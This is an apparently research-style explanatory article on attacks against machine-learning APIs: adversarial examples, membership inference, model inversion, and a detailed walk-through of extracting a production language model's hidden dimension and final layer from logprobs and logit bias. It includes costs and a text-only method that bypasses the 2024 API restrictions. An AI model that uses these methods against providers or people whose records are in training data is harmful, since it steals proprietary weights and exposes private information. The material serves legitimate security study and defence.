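Later attacks get part of the slope from a surrogate, a similar classifier that the attacker downloads or trains. The attacker can calculate gradients on the surrogate and use the API only to correct them. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks. Its main tests of untargeted attacks on ImageNet limited changes to 0.03 and queries to 10,000. The best attack using scores (MCG) and the best using labels (CISA) both used a surrogate.

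Some attackers don't need the target's API, because an adversarial example for one classifier often fools others. The best combination of methods that Zheng and colleagues tried fooled the target 78.5% of the time on average, without querying it. The perturbation limit was again 0.03, and any wrong label counted as a success. Examples designed to produce a label the attacker chose transfer much less reliably. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of such examples transferred.

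*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still reports a gap between scores and labels. It says powerful score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, whereas label-only attacks need thousands. It doesn't say how much these attacks may change the image, and dozens of queries can't be enough for every image. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Square Attack, one of the most efficient score-based methods, takes a median of 2,442 queries on the 5% of images that are hardest to attack. Zheng and colleagues found that such images lie far from the classifier's decision boundary, and that newer architectures such as vision transformers take more queries to fool than older ones such as ResNet-50.

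Scores therefore matter most to an attacker who needs the classifier to return a particular wrong label. An attacker who only wants to get a photograph past a filter can do it with labels alone for a few dollars, or with a surrogate model for free.

### Was this record in the training data?

A classifier is usually more confident about its training records than about new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they had the disease.

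*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the standard way to learn how a model's outputs on its training records differ from its outputs on other records. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data similar to the target's. They know which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can query it with those records and with others, and label the outputs "in" or "out". They then train a classifier on these labeled outputs and apply it to the target's outputs. The paper's targets included models trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's.

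Much of this setup turned out to be unnecessary. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a simpler attack that classifies a record as training data if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and reports that this is nearly as accurate as using a neural network trained on shadow models' outputs.

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) objects that both kinds of attack raise too many false alarms or have low accuracy, because models give similar outputs for any record they classify correctly, whether or not they learned from it. This is a good objection, because false alarms can far outnumber correct accusations when few of the candidate records were in the training data. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data (members), an attack that is right about 60% of members and 60% of non-members flags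 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so about 1.5% of its accusations are correct. An attack that recognises only 10% of members but wrongly flags just 0.1% of non-members flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half its accusations are correct. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the second attack would look worse, with 55% accuracy against 60% for the first.

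For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack identifies) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. They found that most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and that their own Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates.

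LiRA drops the single threshold. As *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains, adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves membership inference. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record in question and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the scores in each case. They then ask which curve better explains the target's score. In this invented example, each curve has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale:

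| Record | Typical score if left out | Typical score if included | Target's score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Unusual patient | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.85 | 41 |

The ordinary patient's score would be high whether or not the record was in the training data, so it is hardly evidence of membership. The unusual patient's score is 41 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker using a threshold of 0.9 would still conclude that the ordinary patient's record was in the training data and the unusual patient's was not.

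The attack sends very few queries to the API, sometimes just one per record, because most of the work is in training shadow models. The original version uses only the confidence in the record's true class, according to *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024). For a training record, that class is usually the one with the top score. Returning only the top score instead of all scores would therefore do little to hinder this attack, although it made targeted adversarial examples require four times as many queries.

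*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) claims an improvement of over 25% in the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates. Whether such attacks work on language models is more disputed.

### Membership from hard labels

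If the API returns only a label, such as "cat", an attacker can still measure how robust that label is to changes in the input. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) does this by changing a record slightly and checking whether it keeps its label. A training photograph is more likely than a new one to keep its label when it is shifted, rotated or given added noise, because it usually lies further from the classifier's decision boundary. The attacker can count how many altered copies keep the label, as Ilyas and colleagues did, or measure the distance to the boundary with a method like HopSkipJump.

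Returning only hard labels therefore makes membership harder to infer but doesn't prevent it. *OSLO* (2024) observes that label-only attacks usually need many queries, while LiRA can manage with one, and that they struggle to reach high true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. It proposes a label-only attack that needs only one query. Scores are still useful to an attacker who wants to identify a few members with near certainty.

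### Working back from a score to an input

Model inversion uses scores to infer something the attacker doesn't know about an input. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) develops attacks that use the confidence values an API returns with its predictions. The attacker tries to infer a person's answer to a sensitive question from decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys, and a named person's appearance from face-recognition networks.

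The bank's loan model from earlier illustrates the survey case. An attacker knows that an applicant earned $200,000 and repaid the loan, and wants to know whether they had $100,000 of other debt. The model gives a repayment score of 0.870 without the debt and 0.750 with it. Since the applicant did repay, "no debt" is the better guess. Hard labels wouldn't help, because the label is "approve" both times. The scores help only slightly. If half of such applicants have the debt, the scores raise the attacker's confidence in "no debt" from 50% to about 54%.

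This may not expose training data at all. The same calculation works equally well for an applicant who has never dealt with the bank, because it relies on a general connection between debt and repayment. The attacker has learned something private, but not necessarily because the person's record was in the training set.

The face attack works more like the search for an adversarial example. In the procedure described in Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, the documentation for a security-testing tool, the attacker starts from a neutral image, queries the model, changes the image in the direction that raises the confidence for the chosen class, and repeats until the score stops rising. The random-pattern method of estimating gradients reduces the number of queries here too. The result is the input that the model associates most strongly with the class. If the class is one person, the result may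 resemble that person's face, but for a class like "dog" it would be a composite rather than any particular training photograph.

### Distorting the scores

A provider can defend against membership inference by altering the scores it returns just enough to mislead an attacker. *MemGuard* (2019) calculates a small amount of noise that would make the attacker's classifier misjudge whether a record was in the training data, and adds that noise to the scores with a certain probability. In effect, this turns the scores into an adversarial example. The method limits how much the scores can change and keeps the top-scoring class the same, so customers can still use them. It outperformed earlier defences in the paper's tests.

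Because MemGuard never changes the winning class, it can't weaken an attack that uses only labels. The model's decision boundary is still further from the training records than from other records, and the attacker can still measure that distance. However much noise it adds, MemGuard can protect the training data no better than returning labels without scores would. That still helps, because label-only attacks need more queries and have trouble at low false-positive rates.

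*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence only against attacks that use scores to fool a classifier. Multiplying every logit by the same random positive number would spoil the comparison between the scores from two nearly identical queries. As with the bank's model, it would not change the label, so HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, would still work.

Defensive distillation, an older defence, made misclassified inputs harder to find by one method but left them close to the original inputs. The developer trains a network with its softmax at a high temperature, then runs it at a temperature of 1. If the training temperature was 20, a gap between two logits that counted as 1 in training now counts as 20, and the higher-scoring class gets a score of 0.999999998. Scores that close to 1 barely move when the input changes, so gradient attacks have almost no slope to follow. Their success rate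 fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but returned to almost 100% when researchers applied the same attacks to the logits. Brendel and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, on distilled networks. For handwritten digits, the changes needed to fool them were about the same size as for ordinary networks. For small colour photographs, the changes were somewhat larger but still tiny.

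A provider can instead look for signs of an attack in the queries. To fool a classifier, an attacker sends thousands of nearly identical images, which few honest customers do. *Blacklight* (2020) detects this similarity and caught the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. This method works whatever the API returns, but it can't catch an attacker who uses only a surrogate model.

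Removing the weakness requires changing the model. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, which moves the decision boundary away from ordinary inputs. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers and found that even the most advanced struggled against simple adversarially trained models. The remedy for membership inference is differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

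Making a classifier harder to fool can conflict with protecting its training data. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records in particular, and *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* shows that it can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference. A provider who trains a classifier to resist manipulated photographs may therefore have a new reason to withhold its scores.

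## How do log-probabilities and logit bias reveal a production model's last layer?

The methods that calculate a classifier's weights fail on a whole language model, but its last layer is simple enough to attack on its own. That layer is the projection matrix W, with one row per token and one column for each of the h numbers in the model's internal state. In a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension h of 4,096, W computes all 100,000 logits for a prompt from just 4,096 numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this fact to find the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and the projection matrix of two.

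An attacker first has to reconstruct all the logits from the few logprobs an API returns, then work out h and W from them. The second step is easier to explain first, so suppose for now that the API returns every logit.

### Counting the hidden dimension

Suppose also that the toy model, whose vocabulary is *hot*, *cold*, *weak* and *gone*, has a hidden dimension of 2. Its internal state is (2, 1) after "The tea is", (1, 1) after "The soup is" and (1, −1) after "The coffee is". To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row of W by the corresponding number in the state and adds the products. The row for *weak* is (1, −2), so its logit after "The tea is" is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 0.

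| Token | Row of W | Logit after "The tea is" | After "The soup is" | After "The coffee is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hot* | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *cold* | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| *weak* | 1, −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| *gone* | −1, 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The caller sees only the last three columns, where the coffee column is twice the tea column minus three times the soup column. For *weak*, for example, 2 × 0 − 3 × (−1) = 3. Every other prompt's column is also a mixture of the tea and soup columns, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 1).

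The same is true of a real model, with h in place of 2. Its logit vectors have one entry per token, but they all lie in an h-dimensional subspace. The logit vector from each of the first h prompts normally adds a new direction, and every later one is a mixture of the earlier ones. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting more than h logit vectors and counting the independent directions among them.

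Software counts the independent directions in a set of vectors using singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions. The three columns of toy logits have singular values of 4.03, 2.79 and 0, so they extend in two directions. Real logits contain rounding errors, which turn the zeros into small numbers. If the last coffee logit were −2.01 instead of −2, the third singular value would be about 0.002. That is more than 1,000 times smaller than the second, so the attacker finds the count by looking for the largest drop between neighbouring singular values.

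Carlini and colleagues checked the method on models with published weights. Pythia-1.4B has a hidden dimension of 2,048. With 1,024, 1,536 or 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, so an attacker could have learned only that the hidden dimension was at least as large as the number of prompts. With 2,560 or 3,072 prompts, the number of substantial values stopped growing, and the largest drop came after the 2,047th.

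In a post about the paper, Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension to normalisation, a step just before the last layer that rescales the internal state. One common version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the state's average, which removes one dimension. Most models then add a fixed offset that should restore it, but perhaps too weakly for this test to detect.

An attacker can use this quirk to learn whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a version that only rescales. Subtracting the average logit vector from each logit vector cancels the offset, so one direction disappears if the model uses LayerNorm, while no direction disappears if it uses RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found that a direction disappeared in data from OpenAI's ada and babbage, two sizes of GPT-3, which indicates that both use LayerNorm.

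The estimated dimension was within 1 of the true value for five of the six open models tested, including LLaMA 65B, which has a dimension of 8,192. The exception was GPT-2 Small, estimated at 757 instead of 768. At the model's usual precision, its internal states vary in only 757 directions. With 64-bit arithmetic, they vary in all 768, but only very slightly in the last dozen or so. The attack therefore measures how many directions a model uses, which can be slightly fewer than its architecture allows.

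Low precision otherwise hinders this attack much less than it did the attacks on classifiers, which needed 64-bit outputs. Compressing Llama-7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 or even 4 did not meaningfully change the result or the number of prompts needed.

An attacker can find h using logits for slightly more than h tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, so roughly h × h logits are enough. Recovering W requires logits for every token, which makes it several times more expensive.

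### Recovering the matrix, up to a point

The caller can use the tea and soup columns as a copy of W. In this copy, the row for *hot* is (2, 1) and the row for *weak* is (0, −1). Neither row matches its true row in W, but the copy still gives correct logits if the internal states change to match the copy. For "The coffee is", the copy's state is (2, −3), because the coffee column is twice the tea column minus three times the soup column. The logit of *hot* is then 2 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = 1, which is correct.

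The copy equals W · G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the true internal states for tea and soup. If the caller knew G, they could undo it and get W. But they can't find G with more queries, because two different models can give the same logits for every prompt:

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)

The left side describes a model with a different last layer, W · G, and earlier layers that produce the state G⁻¹ · g(p) instead of g(p). Since G⁻¹ cancels G, the API's answers would be identical.

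For a real model, G is an h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues collect more than h logit vectors in a matrix Q, instead of picking h columns, and factorise Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. This is the same computation that reveals h. The first h columns of U · Σ are again W times an unknown h × h matrix, and the extra prompts make them more precise.

To test this on the open models, the researchers calculated the G that best aligned the copy with the true W and measured the remaining difference. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. An attacker couldn't do this alignment without the original weights.

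The ambiguity is small compared with what the attacker learns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and G about 17 million. The copy keeps some properties of W that don't depend on G. For example, the attacker can use it to find tokens that the model will never choose at temperature 0, whatever the prompt.

In theory, normalisation reduces the ambiguity further. It puts all the internal states on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape knows W up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many numbers unknown. But for a hidden dimension of 2,048, this would take about 2.1 million logit vectors instead of just over 2,048, and the attacker would have to solve a system of equations with about 2.1 million unknowns. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only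 on Pythia-14M, a much smaller model. They also prove that no attacker can remove the remaining ambiguity through the API.

### From a few logprobs to all the logits

A caller who has all the logprobs can do the same calculation with one adjustment. The offset between logits and logprobs differs from prompt to prompt, which can add one dimension, so logprobs span at most h + 1 dimensions, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove the extra dimension by subtracting each vector's average. For "The tea is", subtracting the average logprob, −1.940, leaves 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Subtracting the average logit, 0.5, from the logits gives the same four numbers.

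An API returns logprobs for only a few tokens. An attacker can use logit bias to bring any other token into that set, but the bias also changes the total in the softmax, so the returned logprob isn't simply the original plus the bias.

The solution is to compare two tokens in the same answer. Let R, the reference token, be the most likely token without any bias, and let i be the token the caller wants to measure. The caller adds B to the logit of i and leaves R alone. If S is the sum of the exponentials after the bias, the two logprobs are:

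y_R = z_R − ln S

y_i = z_i + B − ln S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ln S, which the caller doesn't know:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The published paper by Carlini and colleagues has −B in this equation, but their definition of the biased logprob gives +B, as does the equivalent formula from Finlayson and colleagues.

In the toy model, suppose the API returns the top two logprobs and the caller wants the logit of *gone*. After "The tea is", *hot* is the most likely token and serves as the reference. A bias of 5 raises the logit of *gone* from −1 to 4:

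| Token | Logit | Logit with bias | Exponential | Returned logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hot* | 2 | 2 | 7.389 | −2.185 |
| *cold* | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | not shown |
| *weak* | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | not shown |
| *gone* | −1 | 4 | 54.598 | −0.185 |

The exponentials add up to 65.705, whose logarithm is 4.185. From the two returned logprobs, the caller calculates −2.185 − (−0.185) + 5 = 3, which is the true gap between 2 and −1. Subtracting B instead of adding it would have given −7, which is impossible because the reference token has the highest logit.

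As with complete logprobs, the caller learns only the differences between logits, so they usually set the reference token's logit to zero.

An API that returns the top five logprobs lets the caller measure four tokens per query. The caller adds the same large bias to all four, and the reference token still appears in the top five because it has the highest logit of the unbiased tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25,000 queries give all the logits for one prompt. OpenAI allowed biases on up to 300 tokens per query, and this method needs only four.

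### Making each query count

W has as many entries as h logit vectors have in total, so at four logits per query, the attack takes about a quarter of a query per parameter. The exact attack on a digit classifier took about 30 queries per parameter.

Carlini and colleagues reduce the number of queries further by asking for longer replies. They add a large bias to one token so that the model keeps repeating it. They add a slightly smaller bias to four others, which then appear in the top five at every position. In the toy case, the model might continue "The tea is" with "hot hot hot". The logits at the second position are those for the prompt "The tea is hot", and the logits at the third are those for "The tea is hot hot". A reply of m tokens gives four logits for each of m different prompts.

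Longer replies lower the attacker's cost per logit because providers charge by the token and gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every query. With a one-token prompt and a one-token reply, the attacker pays for nine tokens to learn four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit. With a 100-token reply, they pay for 108 tokens to learn 400 logits, or 0.27 tokens per logit. OpenAI's old echo option would have offered a similar saving on the prompt's tokens.

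The caller can also save queries by doing without the reference token. Adding a bias of B multiplies a token's odds by exp(B), so dividing the biased odds by exp(B) recovers the original ones. In the toy case, *gone* has a probability of 0.831 after a bias of 5, which gives odds of about 4.92. Dividing by exp(5), or 148.4, gives odds of 0.0331, which is the correct original probability of 0.032. The caller could learn five logits per query this way from a top-5 API, and one per query even from a top-1 API.

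Doing without a reference token is less reliable, though. With a bias of 50, the probability of *gone* would be so close to 1 that 64-bit arithmetic would round it to exactly 1, making its odds infinite. If the bias were too small, the token wouldn't appear in the answer. The attacker sometimes has to repeat a query with a different bias, so this method needs more queries than the one with a reference token.

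Finlayson and colleagues also had to deal with OpenAI's API giving different logprobs for identical queries. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware with slightly different results. They solved this by leaving two tokens unbiased. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' logprobs, so the gap shows which copy answered. In the toy model, the logprobs of *hot* and *cold* differ by exactly 1, so an answer in which they differ by 1.002 must have come from another copy.

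Leaving a second token unbiased reduces each top-5 answer to three new logits, and the caller has to collect enough answers from one copy of the model. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that with four copies, this raises the number of queries per prompt from 25,000 to about 133,000. Carlini and his co-authors don't seem to have had this problem, perhaps because they used a more stable version of the API.

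Once an attacker has found the subspace, each new prompt requires far fewer measurements. For example, a caller who has the tea and soup columns might measure only *hot* and *cold* after "The coffee is" and get 1 and −1. The only mixture that fits is twice the tea column minus three times the soup column, so *weak* must have a logit of 3 and *gone* a logit of −2. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the caller needs to measure only about 4,096 logits for each new prompt and can calculate the rest. Finlayson and colleagues point out that any attack that relies on full outputs then needs only about one twenty-fifth as many measurements.

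### One logprob and a bias of −1

A cautious provider might return only the top token's logprob and accept only two bias values, 0 and −1. The caller could then lower a token's logit slightly but could not raise it to make the token appear in the answer. Carlini and colleagues show that the caller can still recover every token's probability.

Lowering the logit of an unlikely token makes all the other tokens very slightly more likely, including the top one. The size of the effect depends on how likely the lowered token was. Let y be the top token's logprob without a bias and y′ its logprob when token t has a bias of −1. If p is the original probability of t, the bias reduces its contribution to the softmax total from p to p/e, where e is about 2.718. The total shrinks by a factor of 1 + (1/e − 1) · p, so:

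y − y′ = ln(1 + (1/e − 1) · p)

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

In the toy model, the top token after "The tea is" is *hot*, with a logprob of −0.44019. When the caller gives *gone* a bias of −1, the logprob of *hot* becomes −0.41972. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.02047, and from this single change the formula gives the probability of *gone*, p = 0.032. The formula's result is a probability, although the paper's main text calls it a logprob. The logprob of *gone* is the logarithm of p, −3.440.

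This needs one query for each token, plus one without a bias for each prompt. Its weakness is precision. If a token has a probability of one in a million, the bias changes the top logprob by only about 0.0000006, and most tokens in a large vocabulary are unlikely. Carlini and colleagues compared the precision of the three methods, where each extra bit halves the error:

| Returned detail | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
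|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | Compare with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 logprobs | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only | Bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

Their attacks without any logprobs took more queries than these.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

The idea dates from 2020, but Carlini and colleagues saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI gave them permission to test it, and they used the method with a reference token and long replies on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

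| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use. Finding a dimension took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each gpt-3.5-turbo model.

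The researchers recovered complete matrices only for ada and babbage, for $16 in total. After the best alignment with the real weights, these matrices had typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. The paper says at one point that both attacks worked on all five models, but its results mark full extraction as not carried out for the other three, to protect their weights. The claim that someone could have taken gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer for a few thousand dollars is therefore an estimate, though it seems a safe one because the extra work consists of more queries of the same kind.

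According to Carlini and colleagues, Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too, but their tests on production models covered only OpenAI's, because only OpenAI had given permission in advance. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable, because its API had never offered logit bias. (The researchers deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI.)

### An independent estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and published an estimate that OpenAI had not confirmed. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full probability distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo, version 0125. The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

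They nevertheless think the hidden dimension is 4,096. Designers usually choose a power of two or a sum of powers of two, which makes 4,096 and 4,608 the obvious candidates. Errors in the collected data can only add directions, so the measured dimension is more likely to be too high than too low. If 504 of the distributions were corrupted, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would appear to have a dimension of 4,600.

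That would mean about one in twelve distributions was corrupted, while 4,608 is within the measured range and needs no such explanation. On open Pythia models, the method gave a clear drop at exactly the right dimension, but none of those models had a dimension above 1,024 or was accessed through an unstable API. The evidence therefore supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports 4,096 in particular. The number OpenAI confirmed to Carlini's team can't resolve this, because it is secret and applies to other versions of the model.

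Finlayson and colleagues estimate from the width of 4,096 that gpt-3.5-turbo has around 7 billion parameters, since most known models of that width have about that many. They acknowledge that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have far more parameters at the same width. The attack measures width directly, but any figure for total size depends on guesses about the rest of the design.

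### The layers that stayed secret

Neither team recovered any layer before the last, which is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the last layer's projection matrix has about 131 million entries, or 2% of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, the share is about 0.4%.

Attacks on ReLU classifiers move from one layer to the next. An attacker who has a copy of W can similarly go back one step and calculate the internal state for any prompt, up to the unknown matrix G. But that state comes from normalisation, which isn't linear, and before it are many layers with further non-linear functions. The attacker can't count dimensions there in the same way because, according to Carlini and colleagues, a single non-linearity is enough to break the attack. They say that extending it directly to the whole model is probably impossible.

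Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. It is mostly valuable as information about a model whose maker wanted to keep its size secret, and as proof that an API can leak exact parameters. Finlayson and colleagues agree that a competitor would gain little, because neither the hidden dimension nor the subspace would help it train a better model. They are more interested in honest uses of the subspace, such as checking whether a provider has changed its model.

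Later theory suggests that the low-dimensional pattern in the logits extends beyond a single token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) looks for this pattern in logits over whole sequences, without using the model's weights. The projection matrix alone doesn't explain a pattern across tokens, because it limits the logits at each position separately.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) arranges these logits in a table with one row for each opening text and columns for its possible continuations. If mixing a small number of rows can produce all the others, a much simpler model can reproduce the original's behaviour exactly. The simpler model keeps a short list of numbers as its state and updates them with a linear step that depends on the latest token. Someone who learned such a model from an API would have a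 copy of the original's behaviour but not the weights in its earlier layers.

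## What did OpenAI and Google restrict, and does it stop the extraction?

After OpenAI and Google learned of the attack on the last layer, they kept offering logprobs but limited how a caller could combine them with logit bias. This makes the extraction at least ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it on a model that still accepts a logit bias.

### What changed in March 2024

OpenAI had already stopped callers from using echo and logprobs together in 2023, though it still allowed either alone. Carlini and colleagues built a working version of their attack that November and warned the affected companies in December. That same month, OpenAI added logprobs to Chat Completions, its API for chat models, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

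In OpenAI's API, a logit bias still influences which token the model produces but no longer affects the returned logprobs. Carlini and colleagues confirm that OpenAI made this change after they disclosed the attack. The changelog doesn't mention it, so developers had to work it out themselves. One developer described the change in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, and dated it to 3 March. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported the same behaviour as of 4 March and added that the API would now return 20 logprobs instead of 5.

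Much less is public about Google's change. Carlini and colleagues say that both companies limited queries that use logprobs and logit bias together, but not whether Google's API refuses such queries, ignores the bias as OpenAI's does, or does something else. They also give no exact date, though a 90-day wait that began in December and was over before 3 March must have ended only a few days earlier.

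The toy model shows why OpenAI's change breaks the reference-token method. After "The tea is", the caller adds a bias of 5 to *gone* and asks for the top two logprobs:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Token produced at temperature 0 | *gone* | *gone* |
| Returned logprobs | *gone* −0.185, *hot* −2.185 | *hot* −0.440, *cold* −1.440 |

The method takes the difference between the logprobs of *gone* and *hot* in the same answer, but the answer no longer includes a logprob for *gone*. The slower method, which lowers a token by 1 and measures the change in the top logprob, also fails, because the logprob of *hot* now stays at −0.440 whatever the caller does. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 logprobs helps little, because the caller sees the same 20 tokens every time and the other 99,980 in a vocabulary of 100,000 stay hidden.

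The change would be useless if the API also reported the original logprob of whichever token the model produced, because a caller could then force the model to produce each token in turn and read its logprob. The developer who dated the change had hoped to look up particular tokens in a similar way, but found that the API gave probabilities only for the most likely ones.

### Finding logits from the text alone

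Logit bias still affects which token the model produces, which is enough to measure a logit. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic method, in which the caller sets the temperature to 0 and searches for the smallest bias that makes the model produce another token. That bias equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit.

Suppose the caller wants the gap between *hot* and *gone*, and assumes that it is between 0 and 40. A bias of 20 on *gone* produces *gone*, so the gap is below 20. Biases of 10 and 5 also produce *gone*, but 2.5 produces *hot*, so the gap is between 2.5 and 5. The caller keeps trying the middle of the remaining range and closes in on the true gap of 3. Each query halves the range, so the number of queries is

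log₂(range / precision) = log₂(40 / 0.01) ≈ 12

Twelve queries per token come to 1.2 million per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000. The reference-token method needed 25,000.

The logprobs that OpenAI still returns can turn such a gap into a probability. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering logit bias, temperature-0 output and the top token's logprob. In the toy case the caller subtracts the gap of 3 from the logprob of *hot*, −0.440, and gets −3.440 for *gone*, which is correct. (The paper adds the bias instead of subtracting it, which would give *gone* a probability far above 1.)

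Carlini and colleagues reduce the number of queries by testing many tokens at once. If the caller adds 20 to *cold*, *weak* and *gone* together, the model produces *cold*. The caller learns that the gap between *hot* and *cold* is below 20 and that *cold* has a higher logit than *weak* and *gone*, so one query gives three comparisons instead of one. The attacker's software keeps a range of possible values for every token and narrows all the ranges after each answer.

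The choice of biases matters because the caller learns little from an answer they could have predicted. If the caller always sets each bias to the middle of that token's range, the model usually returns a token with a wide range. The best version of the attack adjusts the biases so that every token in the batch has a similar chance of being returned.

| Returned detail | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
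|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs that respond to the bias | Compare with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Text only | One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Text only | Many tokens, middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Text only | Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

A better algorithm is unlikely to reduce the 3.7 queries per logit by much. OpenAI allowed biases on 300 tokens per query, so each answer is one of about 300 possibilities and carries at most 8.2 bits. A logit in a range of 100, measured to 18 binary places, takes about 24.6 bits to specify, so the attacker needs at least 3 queries per logit. This limit assumes that every value in the range is equally likely. Real logits probably cluster, which an attacker could exploit, but Carlini and colleagues leave that to future work.

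### What the extraction now costs

Carlini and colleagues say that their attack is ten times cheaper when logprobs and logit bias can be used together. They estimated that extracting the whole matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version. Without the combination, it would cost $20,000 or $80,000.

The true factor may be higher. The ratio of 3.7 to 0.25 is already about 15, and the attacker also loses the benefit of long replies, because a reply of "hot hot hot" reveals very little without logprobs.

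Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without. The second figure is too low for their method, a search that halves the range with each query. They allow 8 queries per token, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the range to the precision, but halving requires the base-2 logarithm, about 27, which raises the cost to about $54,000. Carlini and colleagues' best method, at 3.7 queries per logit and lower precision, would cost about $7,600. These estimates assume an API that always gives the same answer, and real attacks cost more. Still, a competitor could easily afford the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars needed without logprobs, though a hobbyist wouldn't spend that much.

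Most of that work only has to be done once. After someone has mapped the subspace, each new prompt takes about 15,000 queries without logprobs instead of 370,000. Finlayson and colleagues point out that whoever maps it can publish the result for others to use. The map remains valid until the provider changes the last layer.

### Removing or replacing logit bias

Removing logit bias altogether would stop every version of the attack described so far. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, although Carlini and colleagues think settings such as temperature could also leak logits.

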